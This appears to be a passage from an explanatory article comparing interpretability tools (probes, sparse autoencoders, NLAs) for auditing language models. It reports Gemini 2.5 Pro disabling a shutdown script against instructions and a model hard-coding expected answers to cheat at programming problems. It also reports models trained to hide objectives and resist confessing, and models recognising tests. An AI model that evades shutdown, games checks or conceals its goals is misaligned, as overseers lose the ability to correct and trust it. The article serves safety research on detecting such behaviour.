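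An engineer could also read the passages that score highest on a flattery probe, as Goodfire did with its reward-hacking probe. But a probe gives only one direction, so several causes would appear mixed together, while a dictionary might separate them.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a problem that matters for safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect requests with harmful intent. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The final test used new datasets, jailbreaks and disguises.

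A linear probe on the raw activations scored an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. No single feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. The team had expected the opposite. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

This was partly because the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more serious loss using artificial data with known features. Three of the four types of sparse autoencoder they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, despite explaining about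 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder, but a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still lack the concept behind a fault.

The DeepMind comparison was slightly unfair to features, because the linear probe benefited from a data problem that features had helped the team find and fix. While preparing the data, the team noticed that a feature for question marks separated the two classes, since only the harmless examples included questions. They removed this and similar differences before training any of the final probes. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, though they accept that the method Kantamneni's team used might have worked.

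After these results, and similar ones from other groups, DeepMind's team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still expected the autoencoders to help explore mysterious failures, which is closer to an investigator's work than classifying prompts is.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic tested whole investigations in a 2025 auditing game. Four teams investigated a model that secretly exploited supposed biases in reward models, such as the preference for chocolate described in the section on the J-lens. Three teams found this objective. Later that year, Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents so that it could repeat the test.

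The agents' results made sparse autoencoders look like an indirect way to search the training data. The model had learned about the biases from synthetic documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on a corpus without those documents. An engineer who can search the training data would have less reason to use an autoencoder that works only when trained on that data.

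In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same kind of objective. The fictional study listed 52 biases, and the model had learned to act on 47 of them. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic text without the synthetic documents, then gave different combinations of tools to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to show that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models, rather than just list the habits.

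| What the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | The agent could find the root cause | No reliable help |
| All the training data | More wins | No reliable help |
| Only the pretraining data, which held the documents | No benefit | No reliable help |

In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the unnecessary chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none that connected them.

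The last row of the table covers agents that could search only the pretraining data. They searched for phrases like "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. They did better than agents that could search everything, because those agents assumed the fault came from later training and looked mostly there. With a better search plan, the agents that could search everything might not have needed the NLA either.

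These results are the best evidence that an internal tool can outperform simpler methods in an investigation, but they have limits. The researchers built the NLA from the misaligned model itself, as a developer would in practice, so the NLA's weights already contained what the model had learned from the documents. They also read activations at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, a hint that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have. They adjusted the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favours the NLA. The results cover only one model with one objective, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

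### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools on a much wider range of targets in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and hostility to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained two copies on documents describing it and two on example conversations. They then trained one copy in each pair not to confess using a weaker method, and the other using a stronger method that directly penalised confessions.

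An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. The researchers added one tool at a time and ran the agent 16 times on every model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
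| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

All three of the best tools work from outside the model, by giving it unusual inputs that its training not to confess may not cover. Most chat products do not let users enter such inputs. Help from a second model mattered because the agent rarely used these tools well by itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion without a helper, the agent never tried the tool.

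Internal tools helped only on the easiest targets. The five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessions. The average changed by less than a point on those that had learned from conversations, and the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model. Activation oracles did somewhat better, beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

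In one case, sparse autoencoders helped, but less than some other tools. Using ordinary chat, the agent found one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Adding features about AI governance and criticism of government raised this to 8, while an activation oracle raised it to 14 and two of the outside tools raised it to 15. No internal tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent found that behaviour in almost every run when the model was asked to write the user's side of the conversation and invented users who worked at Anthropic.

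Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the tool. For a model that cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty caused a different problem. The steered models confessed to things they did not do, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. A more capable agent, or an experienced person, might get more from the same evidence.

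*AuditBench* measures whether an agent can identify what a model does, which is easier to do without looking inside the model than working out why it does it. The agent reliably found flattery just by chatting with the model. An investigator with a flattering chatbot already knows that it flatters and wants the cause, so the audit of the reward-model objective is closer to their task. The benchmark also predates the publication of NLAs and the J-lens. Its behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, which Sheshadri and colleagues say may make them easier to find than faults that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

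### Start with the simplest method, or search for the unexpected?

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team, disappointed with dictionaries, published general advice on choosing methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the quickest methods, including prompting, reading the written reasoning, probes and simple steering, and using complicated ones only when these fail. The argument is that quick methods give more insight per hour, and that internal methods are no more rigorous than others because both can mislead. Rigour therefore has to come from testing hypotheses and combining evidence.

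The team's main example was Gemini 2.5 Pro. While solving mathematics problems, it sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Gemini always complied when the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, so they fixed the problem without tools for examining the model's internals.

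A second example needed access to activations, but only a simple method for using them. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from sparse autoencoder features, which take far more work to produce.

Defenders usually reply that dictionaries can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, even if simpler methods are better at detecting known ones. DeepMind's team largely agrees, describing sparse autoencoders as powerful for discovery but recommending building a dataset once there is something definite to study. In one project the team supervised, researchers exploring features found some that were active on people and things the model could recall facts about. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar names, or respond "I don't know"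 to simple questions it could otherwise answer. Building a dataset for that concept would have been hard before anyone suspected it existed.

The evidence for trying the simplest method first is strong when the concept is known. For discovering unknown faults, the evidence supports looking inside the model in general more than it supports sparse autoencoders. Individual discoveries, such as the one about familiar names and OpenAI's persona features, are real. But in the two tests that compared tools on unknown faults, sparse autoencoders gave the agents little or no help, while the NLA helped in one. Free text seems to suit discovery better, perhaps because a sentence can connect several odd habits that a sparse autoencoder would list separately.

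*Balancing rigor and utility*, a LessWrong review of DeepMind's proposal, warns that the more researchers optimise for a stand-in task, the less they may learn from it about the real goal. These tests have that weakness, because they use implanted behaviours with known answers as a stand-in for faults whose answer nobody knows. This is a reason to keep trying internal tools on real incidents, but the tools' results on these tests are still poor.

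Simpler methods are also worth trying first because training an NLA takes hundreds of GPU-hours, even for a mid-sized open model. A company that audits its model every month can reuse the NLA across many investigations, and someone using an open model may be able to download one that others have trained. But that much compute is hard to justify for a single bug in a custom model.

The best argument for labelled concepts is that models' written reasoning had become less dependable by 2026. The Gemini case was easy because the model wrote down what confused it. An investigator who had only Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning would have missed the reward that led it to choose even numbers, and the signs that it recognised some tests without saying so.

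Asking the model afterwards is an imperfect substitute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets the model reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time. This approach also depends on the model answering honestly. An NLA receives only a single activation, so hindsight probably affects its output less.

Changing the prompt still works when a model has no readable reasoning. Removing the reward formula was enough to show why Claude chose even numbers, and most of what Anthropic learned about Claude Mythos 5's attacks came from experiments on its behaviour. Losing readable reasoning removes one easy method, which matters most for questions that no change of prompt can isolate. One example is whether a model suspects it is being tested, since any rewrite that makes a prompt look less like a test also changes the task a little.

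### When to look inside

For the flattering chatbot, the simple methods might be enough. In the invented record at the end of the previous section, the comparison with other people's plans and the search of the training data needed no access to activations. An engineer who started with those two steps could have corrected the data and tested the new model without labelling any features.

Someone who has only downloaded the model can't use this method, because they can't search its training data. The method also fails if the search finds nothing, or if every version of the prompt produces the same flattery. It does not help with monitoring, where a probe that takes little compute is worth having from the start.

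A reasonable rule is to spend a day or two reading the model's written reasoning, altering prompts, checking the training data and asking the model direct questions, and to look inside the model only if at least two explanations remain that call for different repairs. Before looking inside, the investigator should write down which internal result would favour each explanation. If they can name the concepts involved, they should train probes on matched examples. Otherwise, they should start with the J-lens or the passages that score highest on a probe trained on the fault itself, then try an NLA or a dictionary if one already exists for the model. If no internal result would change the repair, they should make the repair and spend the remaining time testing it.
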